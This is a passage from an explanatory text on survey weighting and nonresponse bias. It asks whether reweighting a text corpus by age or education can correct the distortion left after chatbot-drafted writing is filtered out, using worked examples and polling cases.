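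Weighting by age alone may not be enough, since education also affects chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) describes a survey weighted to match the US population on age, on gender within age groups, and on age and education together. Matching age and education together helps because a sample can have the right numbers of young people and graduates but too few young graduates. For another survey panel, Pew also weights by religion and political party, using a reference survey to estimate how common each is. The same approach could bring a corpus closer to the population on traits related to values, but only if the compiler knows those traits for each author.

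Chatbot use would be the most useful trait to know. In the 2,000-text example, the filter left 400 of the users' texts, which the example assumes are typical, so weighting them back up to half the corpus gives exactly 55%.

### What weighting leaves wrong

Bethlehem explains that weighting removes bias only if participants and non-participants in each group are alike on average, and warns that researchers seldom have the information to form such groups.

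Weighting by age can make the error worse if young people who use chatbots differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of adults are under 30, and 60% of those young people draft everything with a chatbot. Of these chatbot users, 70% care strongly about achievement, compared with 50% of other young people and 55% of older adults, none of whom use chatbots. The true figure for all adults is then 56.4%. Removing the chatbot users' writing lowers the estimate to 54.5%. Weighting by age restores young people to 20% of the corpus but lowers the estimate further, to 54.0%, because it gives more influence to the remaining young people, who resemble the missing ones less than older adults do.

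This problem has affected election polls. Bethlehem reports that three polls before the 2006 Dutch general election missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party, even though they weighted the answers from their web panels. One predicted 32 seats for the Socialist Party, which won 25. A study that interviewed a random sample face to face missed by an average of 0.4 seats. Its fieldwork began weeks earlier than the polls, so timing gave it no advantage.

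The problem is hardest when the value itself determines whether someone uses AI. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) calls the survey equivalent "non-ignorable" nonresponse, in which the trait researchers want to measure helps cause people not to respond. If people refuse chatbots because they care about authenticity, weighting by age or education would not remove the bias in an authenticity score.

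Statisticians have tried to estimate such effects from signs that people were reluctant to take part. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses respondents' ratings of their interview as a proxy for their willingness to participate. In an example from an American election survey, the correction changed the results only modestly. A compiler could try something similar with the share of each author's texts that survives. If authors who lost most of their texts score higher on achievement than authors who lost few, those who lost everything may score higher still. But the estimate for that last group would depend on the pattern continuing, and the compiler would have none of their writing to check it against.

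Weighting also becomes unreliable when a group has very few texts left. If each group should supply half of the score in the earlier corpus of 2 texts by older people and 14 by younger people, each older text must count seven times as much as a younger one. A single older author then determines a quarter of the score. If that author is unusually traditional, the corpus will make older people look more traditional than they are.

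Meng shows that uneven weights enlarge the error unless they weaken the link between a person's measured value and their presence in the data. With these weights, the error would be about 55% larger if that link stayed as strong as before, and the link would have to weaken by about 35% to keep the error from growing. Survey researchers often limit extreme weights to make results less erratic, though this can leave part of an imbalance in place. Gottfried and colleagues, for example, cap theirs at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

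Weighting cannot represent a group that has no texts. If nobody over 80 has a typing log, the compiler can only merge that group with people in their late sixties and seventies and assume that the two groups have the same values.
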